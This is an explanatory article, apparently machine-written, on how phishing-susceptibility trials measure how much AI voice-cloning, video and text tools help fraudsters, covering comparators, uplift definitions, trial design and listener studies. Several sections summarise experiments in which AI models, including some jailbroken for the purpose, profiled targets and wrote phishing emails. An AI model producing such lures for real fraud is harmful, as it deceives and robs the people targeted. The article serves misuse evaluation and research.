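# Phishing trials on people as a measure of how far voice and video generation tools help fraudsters

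## What is a phishing-susceptibility trial, and what does misuse uplift mean?

Phishing means deceiving someone by message or call into giving up information, access or money. Security researchers study it with phishing-susceptibility trials, experiments that expose people to harmless imitations of fraudulent messages and calls and record how many fall for them. The method developed around email and fake websites in the mid-2000s. Researchers can also apply it to AI models that imitate human voices and faces, to test whether these tools make fraud succeed more often. Evaluators of AI systems call such an increase misuse uplift, which is the rise in a harmful outcome that a tool causes, relative to a stated alternative without it.

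### Lures, voices and video

The lure is the whole deceptive approach to a target: the story, the claimed sender, the medium and the request. Many lures are generic. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Social Phishing*, give the example of a phisher who poses as a large bank or auction site and does reasonably well while knowing almost nothing about the recipient. Voice phishing, often called vishing, uses a phone call or voice message. Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Vishing*, describe callers who pose as an IT department, the police or a relative in need of money. A live caller can adapt to whatever the target says, and the target has no time to stop and think. This makes live calls harder to defend against. It also makes their effect harder to measure, because two people in the same trial may hear rather different lures.

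*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) divides speech-generating models into three main types by their input. Text-to-speech takes written text. Software turns the text into a sequence of speech sounds, an acoustic model predicts how those sounds should develop over time, and a vocoder produces the audible waveform. Voice conversion takes a recording of one speaker, extracts the words and the pitch, and renders them in another speaker's voice. Voice cloning takes text and a sample of a person's speech, of which a few seconds can be enough, and produces new speech that sounds like that person.

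A synthetic voice is any speech that a model generates, and a cloned voice is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular real person. A fraudster can use any fluent synthetic voice to pose as a stranger at a call centre, but needs a cloned voice to pose as the target's daughter or employer. Sun and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a British energy company lost $243,000 to a caller who used an AI imitation of its parent company's chief executive.

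Generated video is video that a model has made or altered. The model typically works from pictures of a face, plus text, speech or another person's movements to drive it, and some systems can replace a face live during a call. The most widely reported fraud using generated video was against the firm Arup in 2024. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a finance employee authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Voice-clone scams against families make up a larger share of reported incidents. Cases like Arup show that the fraud can work, but not whether the same employee would have paid after an ordinary phone call. A trial can help answer that question.

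### How a trial runs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a fraudulent voice message is more effective with a synthetic voice than with a human one. They recruit 400 adults who agree to take part in a study of telephone communication. A computer randomly assigns each person to one of two messages. Both tell the same story and ask the person to ring back and enter a code, and only the voice differs. The human recording is the comparator, the condition against which the researchers measure the tool. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, caution and experience of fraud, so a difference in response larger than chance would produce must come from the voice.

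Over the following week, each participant receives the message at an ordinary hour, and the researchers log who rings back and enters the code. Suppose 40 of the 200 people who heard the synthetic voice do so, and 30 of the 200 who heard the human voice. The compliance rates, meaning the shares of targets who follow the lure's instructions, are then 20% and 15%. The difference of five percentage points is the estimated effect of using the synthetic voice instead of the human one. Afterwards, the researchers debrief everyone, explaining what happened and why, and how to recognise a real attempt.

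Trials commonly take four forms. The cheapest is a survey in which people listen to or watch recordings and judge which are real. It measures recognition, the ability to tell a real voice or video from a generated one, and doesn't require anyone to act on a request. In a role-play trial, participants act a part, such as an office worker answering the phone, and handle invented information, so no real secret is at risk. In a third form, researchers obtain consent for a study but deceive participants about its purpose or about when the lure will arrive, as in the invented trial above. In a field trial, people meet the lure in ordinary life without expecting it. Field trials come closest to real fraud and are the hardest to justify ethically.

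### Where the method comes from

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst describe an early judging experiment that used websites instead of recordings. They recruited 22 students and staff through a university mailing list, paid each $15 and showed them all the same 20 websites, 19 of them in random order. Participants said whether each site was legitimate, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasoning. Afterwards, the researchers reviewed the mistakes with them. On average, participants judged 11.6 of 19 sites correctly, and the best fake fooled 90% of participants.

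The instructions told participants that some sites might be fakes, so Dhamija and colleagues reasoned that ordinary users, who are not on their guard, would probably do worse. That is plausible for recognizing fake sites. But the experiment could not measure a compliance rate, because no participant had to decide whether to enter a real password.

To measure that number, Jagatic and colleagues sent harmless phishing emails in April 2005 to Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. One group received a message that appeared to come from a friend, whose name the researchers had found on public social network pages. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. Both messages linked to a site outside the university with a form for the student's university login. The university's system checked the passwords, and the researchers stored none of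 them. Of the 487 students who received the message from a "friend", 349 (72%) entered a valid login, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) in the control group.

Without the control group, the 72% would be hard to interpret, because it reflects everything in the lure. That includes the university's name in the link, which the researchers suspected helped even the stranger's message succeed. The 56-point gap between the two groups is a much closer estimate of the effect of the friend's name. A voice-cloning trial has the same structure, with a cloned voice in place of the friend's name.

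Warning the students beforehand would have spoiled the measurement, so the university's ethics committee waived consent, and a debriefing email explained the experiment afterwards. The published version of *Social Phishing* (2007) reports that 30 people complained, or 1.7% of the 1,731 participants, counting students whose addresses had been used as forged senders. On a blog for comments, some people called for the researchers to be fired, and nobody admitted falling for the message. Jagatic and colleagues inferred that surveys of self-reported losses probably understate phishing badly, which would make it worth considerable effort to record what people do instead.

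### Misuse uplift and its rival definitions

The developer of a voice model has to judge how much fraud would succeed with the model available but fail without it. People lost money to impostors on the phone long before voice cloning, and some victims of cloned-voice scams would have paid a human impostor too, so counting those scams does not measure what the model would add.

Crime figures give only limited evidence of how much AI helps fraudsters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates AI as very likely to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, because AI systems can do this work and several sources document criminals using them. This is good evidence that AI contributed, but it doesn't show how much. On cyberattacks more broadly, the same report warns that a rise in recorded attacks may come from better detection. Unlike incident counts, trials include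 a comparison group of people who received a similar lure made without the tool. But trials are slow. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that rigorous trials can take many weeks, while developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial that prompted this remark.

Organisations also mean different things by "uplift". The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described human uplift evaluations as assessments of how bad actors might use advanced AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, harmful or not. OpenAI, according to the same paper, seldom uses the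 word, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because a tool may make no difference or make people worse at a task, though they keep it since the field has settled on it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift more broadly, as the expected harm with the model and its safeguards deployed, minus the existing level of harm. The harm could be annual financial damage, which would suit fraud well. No susceptibility trial measures that damage directly, and calculating it would also require an estimate of how many fraudsters would use the model and how often.

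Measured uplift can depend as much on what the model is compared with as on which outcome is measured. A new model may add a lot compared with web search and almost nothing compared with last year's models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparison with existing models can be useful for judging a single release, but warns against relying on it, because each release could look harmless beside the previous one while the total risk kept growing. Developers also don't always state how much uplift would be too much. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines an uplift study as a comparison between a group with access to the model and a group without it, but sets its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a number.

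Susceptibility trials do not fit these definitions well. In most uplift studies, the participant is the person using the AI, such as a novice attempting laboratory work, and researchers measure how well they perform. In a susceptibility trial, the participant is the target, and the researchers act as the fraudster. The trial can show whether a lure works better with a cloned voice, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether the tool lets an unskilled fraudster attempt something new or lets a skilled one make many more calls.

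### Four questions to ask of any trial

Social scientists have long grouped the ways an experiment can mislead into four kinds, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies that scheme to AI. Strength against one kind does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a flawless experiment that measures a badly chosen outcome gives, in the paper's words, "a credible answer to the wrong question".

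A trial has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In a trial about fraud, the outcome should be close to handing over money or information. A survey in which people try to spot cloned voices measures recognition. To draw conclusions about fraud from it, researchers need a further argument that people who fail to spot the clone would also do what the caller asks.

Internal validity concerns whether the tool caused the difference. If the synthetic message is also shorter than the human one, or goes out on a different day, the voice is only one of several possible explanations. Participants can also influence each other's responses by talking. In the Indiana trial, all the messages arrived within three minutes, but 30% of the successful logins came more than twelve hours after the start, which left time for friends to warn each other.

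Statistical validity, which *Principles and Guidelines* calls statistical conclusion validity, is about precision. Jagatic and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals (ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 9% to 23% for the stranger's message and 68% to 76% for the friend's. The first interval is wide because the control group had only 94 people. Its width hardly mattered when the gap between the messages was 56 points, but a group of that size could easily miss a five-point rise in compliance from a cloned voice. Such a trial would have low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for high power at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is worth more than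 a yes-or-no test. The case is stronger for laboratory work, where each volunteer is expensive and there is much to observe, than for a voice message, which people either respond to or do not.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, lures, tools and settings. The Indiana students were young, attended one university and had shared a lot about themselves online; the researchers chose them to resemble typical phishing victims rather than typical students. Their 72% rate does not predict how pensioners would respond to phone calls. In voice and video trials, the tools also change, so a careful estimate for one year's cloning model may be out of date by the time it is published.

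## What must be compared to show that a voice or video tool raises fraud success?

Researchers estimate uplift by subtracting one compliance rate from another:

U = p(tool) − p(comparator)

Here p(tool) is the share of targets who comply when the fraudster uses the tool, and p(comparator) is the share who comply under the stated alternative. In the invented voice-message trial described earlier, with rates of 20% and 15%, U is 5 percentage points, or 50 extra victims for every 1,000 people contacted. The ratio form is p(tool) / p(comparator) = 20 / 15 ≈ 1.33, so compliance is a third higher with the tool.

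The ratio and the difference between compliance rates can leave very different impressions. A tool that raises compliance from 1% to 2% doubles it, but adds only ten victims per 1,000 targets. A tool that raises it from 40% to 50% multiplies it by only 1.25, but adds a hundred victims per 1,000. The difference is the better guide to harm because it shows how many more people are deceived. If researchers publish both rates, readers can calculate either measure.

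U can be zero or negative, and the success rate without the tool limits how high it can be. If 90% of targets already do what a human caller asks, a voice model can add at most ten percentage points.

### The comparator decides the answer

An experiment with emails shows how much the choice of comparator can change U. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities for *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, which was published in 2026 but used models from 2024. Participants stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

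The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of email:

- generic spam, adapted from real messages, about a research workshop
- an invitation to join a research project, which the researchers wrote themselves as the "human expert" email
- an email that an AI tool wrote and sent without help, after searching the web for the recipient and compiling a profile
- an email from the same AI tool, which two of the researchers could correct before it went out

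The outcome was a click on a link to a harmless survey page. The rates therefore measure how often people clicked, not how often they gave up money or a password.

| Email | Share who clicked | U of the fully AI email against it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 11.5% | +42 points | 4.7 |
| Human experts | 54.2% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| AI with human edits | 56.0% | −2 points | 1.0 |
| Fully AI | 53.8% | – | – |

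The AI emails' click rate is the same in every row, but the uplift is 42 points compared with spam and zero compared with the experts' emails. The 42 points matter if the worry is that senders of crude spam will switch to AI. The study found no sign that AI would make skilled phishers more persuasive, though with about 25 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In pilot tests, email providers' filters blocked some of the spam but none of the AI emails. The researchers wanted to measure people's reactions rather than the filters', so they reworded or dropped the blocked messages. The 11.5% click rate for spam therefore applies only to spam that reaches an inbox. Counted per email sent, the AI emails' uplift over spam would be larger, but at most 54 percentage points, since 54% of people clicked on the AI emails.

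The expert comparator was a single email, accidentally sent in two versions. For 11 of its 24 recipients, a formatting error extended the link over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. Measured against the correctly formatted email alone, the AI emails would have an uplift of about 15 percentage points instead of zero. The gap between the two versions is worryingly large for a difference in link formatting, though Heiding and colleagues note that chance could explain it.

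### Who wrote the email, and how much the writer knew

A deeper problem with the comparison with experts is that the emails differed both in who wrote them and in how closely they fitted the reader. The expert email used only a little information about the recipients and described a cross-disciplinary project broad enough to interest anyone in a group of students and researchers. The AI emails drew on an individual profile of each person, and the researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. The two factors are therefore confounded, meaning that the data cannot show how much each contributed.

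Written out, the observed gap is the sum of two unknowns:

observed gap ≈ effect of AI authorship + effect of closer personalisation

The gap between the AI and expert groups was about zero. Perhaps neither personalisation nor authorship mattered, but it is equally possible that personalisation added 15 points and the AI's writing took away 15. Participants' comments suggest that personalisation had some effect. Among those who answered the survey, about 40% in the AI groups said it had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have had to give the experts the same profiles as the AI. They researched and wrote emails by hand for four targets, but only to time the work, which took about 34 minutes per target.

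Other evidence suggests that personalisation can change the result even when the author stays the same. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write all the emails and varied how much information it was given about the recipient. The lowest of four levels included only the person's workplace. The higher levels added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, then a co-worker and a shared project. The 180 working adults in the study knew that the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one.

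With each extra level of personalisation, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so going up three levels multiplies them by 1.28³, or about 2.1. If 20% of people would open the link at the lowest level (an invented figure), about 34% would do so at the highest, a rise of 14 points with no change of author. Participants only said what they would do, and the model was free to change the story and sender from one email to the next, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect of personalisation in a real inbox. Extra detail can also backfire, as participants said that wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

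*Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* also reports a large gap when a hospital sent test emails to its own staff. Most staff could identify the generic messages, but in the first campaign over half clicked on links in the ones tailored to the hospital. Anyone who compares a tailored AI lure with a generic human one should therefore expect a difference even if the AI writes no better than a person.

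### A rate without a comparator

Some trials have no comparator. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California for what was described as a behavioural study on emails. Each volunteer received between one and three AI-written phishing emails, 268 in all, and each email contained a unique link so that the researchers could record who clicked. Twelve of the emails succeeded, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The researchers call these people "compromised", although the link led only to a page explaining the study.

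The 11% is a susceptibility rate. It shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people, but nobody in the study received an email written by a person. If a human-written email would also have caught 11%, the uplift from AI is zero. If it would have caught 5%, the uplift is six points, and if it would have caught 15%, the uplift is minus four points. The university study can't supply the missing rate, because its recipients were mostly students and researchers and its emails used different stories. The students and researchers also received only one email each, whereas some of the older volunteers had up to three chances to click. Counted per email, the older volunteers' rate was 4.5%.

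The results can also be compared by model, but they don't settle whether the choice of model made a difference, because the emails also came from different templates and only 12 drew a click. Meta's models had 8 clicks from 91 emails, xAI's Grok had 3 from 83, and Anthropic's Claude had 1 from 22, while DeepSeek's 40 emails and the 33 from OpenAI's GPT had none. A model could have led because one of its templates made a free offer that happened to appeal to the volunteers.

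### Choosing a baseline

Researchers who accept that they need a comparator still have to choose one. The most widely cited guide is the marginal-risk framework, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, devised for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the additional risk that a model brings to society relative to some reference point, such as older technology or models that only their developers can run. The framework adapts threat modelling from computer security and has six steps:

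1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A susceptibility trial can supply evidence for the fourth step, but its point of comparison has to come from the two steps before it. For voice phishing, the existing risk includes human callers and recorded messages, and the existing defences include call blocking and banks ringing customers back. A trial that ignores those defences estimates how often people would comply if every call got through. Defences can make a large difference. In the hospital's test, clicks on targeted emails fell from over 50% to 21% in a campaign where a spam filter helped staff detect them.

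Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. Hazell's (2023) analysis of spear phishing, for example, described the threat and the existing risk, but gave no account of existing defences and no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it doesn't establish on its own that the model makes society less safe.

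Later writers have mostly adopted the framework unchanged. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists it among the resources for judging how openly to release a model. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) repeats the definition of marginal risk when discussing medical uses. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) extends the idea to AI search tools and proposes comparing them with existing web search. It also notes that the framework gives steps but no exact criteria for assessment.

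This leaves open the hardest choice, which is the baseline. Two analysts could complete all six steps for the same voice model and reach opposite conclusions because they used different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as a more restricted release of the same model. That flexibility is reasonable because a regulator and a developer have different decisions to make, but a claim of "no marginal risk" means nothing without a named baseline.

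### Four comparisons for voice and video

For voice tools, the useful baselines lead to four comparisons:

| Comparison | Who is randomised | What U measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice against human voice, same script | Targets | The effect of replacing the human speaker |
| Cloned familiar voice against unfamiliar voice | Targets | The effect of sounding like someone the target knows |
| New model against tools already available | Targets | What the new model adds to existing ones |
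| Attackers with the tool against attackers without it | Attackers | The effect of access, including how well people use it |

A trial that compares synthetic with human voices has to keep the script the same, or it repeats the confounding in the email study. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used matched AI and human recordings of scam calls, but it measured recognition rather than compliance. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, compared six voice systems with human recordings and gave some of their 4,100 participants a written transcript instead. A transcript is a useful extra comparator because it removes the voice.

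Researchers need to choose the human voice as carefully as the synthetic one. A synthetic voice can more easily outperform a bored research assistant reading from a page than a practised actor. Recording quality, accent and pace can also differ between the human and synthetic recordings. Ideally, several people would record the script, so that the result does not depend on one person's delivery.

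Comparing a familiar voice with an unfamiliar one isolates what cloning adds to ordinary speech synthesis. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of one person's voice and a caller ID the other trusted. The combination proved highly persuasive. But a call from a daughter's number may persuade people whatever the voice, so the result cannot be credited to the clone alone. A larger trial could separate the effects of voice and caller ID by calling some targets in the familiar voice from an unknown number and others in an unfamiliar voice from the trusted number.

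What U measures also depends on the unfamiliar caller's story. Fraudsters without a clone can still claim to be the target's grandson and blame a bad line, or they can pose as a police officer who has arrested the grandson. If the unfamiliar voice also claims to be the grandson, only the voice changes, so U measures the effect of the clone alone. The police story may be closer to what a fraudster without a clone would do, but then U measures the combined effect of the clone and the change of story. Both comparisons are legitimate if researchers say which one they made.

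**New model against existing tools.** A developer about to release a voice model may want to know what it adds to the models that fraudsters can already use. The new model and an existing one should read the same scripts, and researchers should put equal effort into getting good results from each. Otherwise the new model can appear better because its developers know how to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version of the model during a trial. If a commercial voice service improved halfway through, the measured effect would be an average over two versions.

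The same comparisons work for video, and a trial could also compare generated video with a phone call or a video call with the camera off. A fraudster who cannot generate a convincing face may manage with either of these instead of finding a human double.

### Randomising the attackers

Trials that compare voices or models are target-side because they vary what people hear. They should therefore randomise the people who hear it. The researchers operate the tool, usually with time, patience and technical skill, so U describes the tool as used by competent operators.

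Real fraudsters may use the tool badly, give up on it, or use it for something no researcher thought of. An attacker-side trial can capture this by randomising the people who play the attacker, giving some of them the tool and the rest only what they would otherwise have. The trial has to randomise attackers because access to the tool is what varies. If people could choose whether to have the tool, the more capable ones might choose it, and their skill would be mistaken for uplift.

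The clearest recent example is from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomised 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

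Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%), so U is −1.4 points and the ratio is 0.79. Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, but the range included no effect.

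The models in this trial date from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between what the models could do and what novices did with them is more informative. Models of that period had outperformed experts on biology tests, yet 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Testing only the models' answers would have missed all of this, just as a fraud trial that measures only how targets respond misses what happens before the call.

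Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but four people in the control group, which could use the internet, still reported occasional AI use. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. In a fraud trial, a control group without any AI would be even more artificial, because so many people now use it every day. A more realistic control group might have general chatbots but not the voice-cloning tool under test.

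Task difficulty can also hide an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot with ten novices, found that three of the five people without AI completed its task within two attempts, compared with four of the five with AI. If most of the control group can already do the task, there is little room for uplift to appear. The paper recommends choosing a task that few people can complete unaided and that fits a stated threat. For fraud, that means deciding whose abilities to measure. A professional who already runs a call centre may gain almost nothing from a synthetic voice, while someone who does not speak the target's language may gain a great deal, even if targets comply with synthetic and human voices at the same rate.

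The experiment in *Creative Persuasion* (Rajivan and Gonzalez, 2018) could serve as a template. In the first phase, 105 participants played phishing attackers and wrote emails, with incentives for avoiding detection and persuading people to respond. In the second, 340 different participants sorted those emails from harmless ones. An attacker-side test of a voice tool could randomise which attackers get the tool and have targets decide whether to comply instead of sorting messages. Researchers would then compare how many targets each group of attackers persuaded. They would need to count attackers who produced nothing usable as failures, because dropping them would leave only the people for whom the tool had worked.

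### Crossing the script with the voice

A fully automated scam call replaces both the person who writes the script and the person who speaks it. A trial that compares such a call with an entirely human one can show whether the automated call works better, but not whether the script or the voice is responsible. A factorial design can separate the two effects. Researchers randomly assign targets to one of four groups, which cover every combination of script (human-written or AI-written) and voice (human or generated).

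The rates below are invented, for groups of 1,000 people each:

| Invented compliance rates | Human voice | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written script | 10% | 9% |
| AI-written script | 13% | 14% |

Compliance is higher with the fully automated call than with the fully human one by U = 14 − 10 = 4 points, but the table does not support crediting the voice with this difference. The synthetic voice lowers compliance by one point with the human-written script (9 − 10) and raises it by one point with the AI-written script (14 − 13), so its average effect over the two scripts is zero.

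In this invented case, the gain comes from the script. Replacing the human-written script with the AI-written one adds three points when a human speaks (13 − 10) and five when the voice is synthetic (14 − 9), for an average of four. The two-point difference is the interaction, the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the other. Here, the AI-written script works slightly better with the synthetic voice. A real trial would need far more people to establish an interaction that small.

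The design works only if the AI and the human writer have the same information about the target. If the AI receives each person's job and family details while the human writer gets only a name and a phone number, the script factor mixes authorship with personalisation, the same problem as in the email study. Researchers can give both writers an identical fact sheet, or make personalisation a third factor and test eight combinations. They should also use several scripts from each writer, since one unusually good or bad script could otherwise be mistaken for a general difference between people and machines.

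Live calls need looser matching, because nobody can fix in advance what each side will say. Researchers can still give every caller the same opening, facts and request, and then vary how replies are chosen and voiced. In one group, a human operator would read out an AI's replies, and in another, a person would speak their own words through a converter that changes their voice. Both setups could add delays, which the trial would have to equalise across the groups.

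Even when all four rates are known, the uplift of the voice model depends on the baseline. If fraudsters can already get scripts from AI, the lower row of the invented table applies, and the voice model raises the compliance rate by one percentage point. If they still write their own scripts, it lowers the rate by one point. If the alternative is a crude recorded message with a compliance rate of 3%, also invented, the fully automated call has an uplift of 11 points, but most of that may have nothing to do with how human the voice sounds.

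## Does failing to recognise a cloned voice mean falling for a scam?

Most experiments on synthetic speech test whether listeners recognise it rather than whether they do what the voice asks, and one volunteer can judge dozens of clips in half an hour. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, found 12 papers that had tested people on audio, many of them reporting that listeners were right 60% to 80% of the time. A low score measures how easily a cloned voice would defraud someone only if it reflects what listeners can hear, rather than how readily they answer "AI", and if what they hear changes what they do.

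### Telling skill from suspicion

Someone who answers "AI" to every clip will catch every clone, and will also accuse every human caller. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgements made under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell voices apart from the habit of giving one answer. If AI voices are the signal, a hit is an AI voice that the listener calls AI, and a false alarm is a human voice that the listener calls AI. The listener's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

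d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A listener with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2, which means they are good at telling AI voices from real ones. A listener with 84% hits and 84% false alarms catches just as many AI voices but has a d′ of 0, because they say "AI" equally often whether the voice is AI or real.

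A listener's tendency to favour one answer is called response bias. A common measure is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. With AI voices as the signal, a negative c means a bias towards answering "AI" and a positive c means a bias towards "human". The good listener above has a c of zero, and the suspicious one has a c of −1.

### Stock voices reading scam scripts

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in scam calls. They wrote openings for four kinds of scam call, about a bank account, tax, a lottery and a prize. A human and an AI voice each read every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The human speakers were two American men, and the AI voices were two stock male voices from a commercial service, so the study involved no cloning. The human and AI versions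 of each script contained the same hesitations and repetitions. The 22 participants, all adults in the United States, knew that some clips were AI-generated. They heard all 16 in random order and labelled each one "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

Participants identified an average of six of the 16 clips correctly (37.5%), and d′, a measure of how well they could tell AI clips from human ones, was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Participants who had taken security awareness training got an average of 9.6 clips wrong, only slightly fewer than the average of 10 for the whole group.

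Bhatti and colleagues' conclusion that people did reliably worse than random guessing is too strong, because they scored "uncertain" as a wrong answer and then compared the result with 50%. Someone who answered "uncertain" to a quarter of the clips and guessed at random on the rest would average 0.75 × 50% = 37.5%, which is the observed score. The scoring may also explain the mild lean towards "human" that they report, since every "uncertain" lowers the rate of "AI" answers. The d′ near zero is the sounder result, but with 22 listeners and only four speakers, a different pair of actors might have changed it.

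The reasons participants gave help explain why they did so badly. They took pauses, filler words and breathing as signs of a human, and a smooth or monotonous delivery as a sign of AI. But both versions of the script included the hesitations, so they didn't help distinguish human from AI, and some of the human recordings were monotonous.

### Whose voice is it, and is it real?

A voice clone has to sound like a particular person, not just human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using recordings of 220 people and a commercial clone of each voice.

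In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. For genuine recordings of two people with similar voices, the median was only 11%, which suggests the listeners weren't just inclined to say "same".

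In the authenticity test, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The false-alarm rate was therefore 32.6%, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = z(0.608) − z(0.326) ≈ 0.27 + 0.45 ≈ 0.7. People had some ability to detect a clone when they were listening for one, but most accepted the clone as the right person when nobody had raised the possibility that it was artificial.

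The clips in these tests lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners judged authenticity better when clips were longer or unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech. A live scam call is longer and less scripted, so short clips may understate what a target could notice. But Barrington and colleagues point out that people answering a real call may pay less attention to the voice. Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of distraction by giving 30 listeners a light memory task while they judged cloned newsreaders. They found no general loss of accuracy, but a memory task is much less distracting than news that a relative has been in an accident.

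Clones appear to be harder to recognise than stock voices from the same company. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 human voices to two groups of 50 listeners. One group also heard 40 stock AI voices, and the other also heard clones of the 40 human speakers. The average d′ was 1.30 for the stock voices and 0.10 for the clones, and the clones' score was not significantly different from zero.

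The d′ of 1.30 is hard to reconcile with the near-zero result that Bhatti and colleagues got with stock voices. The difference may be because Lavan and colleagues removed breaths from all their recordings and chose human recordings without hesitations, whereas Bhatti and colleagues wrote hesitations into every script. A d′ describes a particular set of recordings and listeners, so neither figure is a safe guess for a new model.

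### Voices the listener knows

The listeners described so far were all judging strangers' voices. In a scam against a family, the target may have known the imitated voice for decades and might notice errors that a stranger would miss.

Evidence on whether knowing a voice helps people recognise a clone of it is limited and mixed. Gohsen and colleagues describe a study in which students heard a clone of their professor and identified it as a clone only 37% of the time. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned interview clips of ten Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish speakers and asked whether they knew each voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices they knew and 73.9% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which familiarity raised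 accuracy from about 50% to about 80%. The newer study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit, but it would probably have detected a gain of 30 points.

For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated the recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy than the recordings. People who knew the voice found the clones about as trustworthy as the recordings, or less so, and gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the original.

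This suggests that results from listeners who don't know the speaker may overstate how well a clone would work on a relative. It is also a reason to measure trust as well as recognition, since a clone can sound slightly wrong to a friend who would not call it fake. But the listeners were rating samples in an experiment, and none of these studies tested how people respond to a phone call asking for help in a family member's cloned voice.

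### Suspicion without skill

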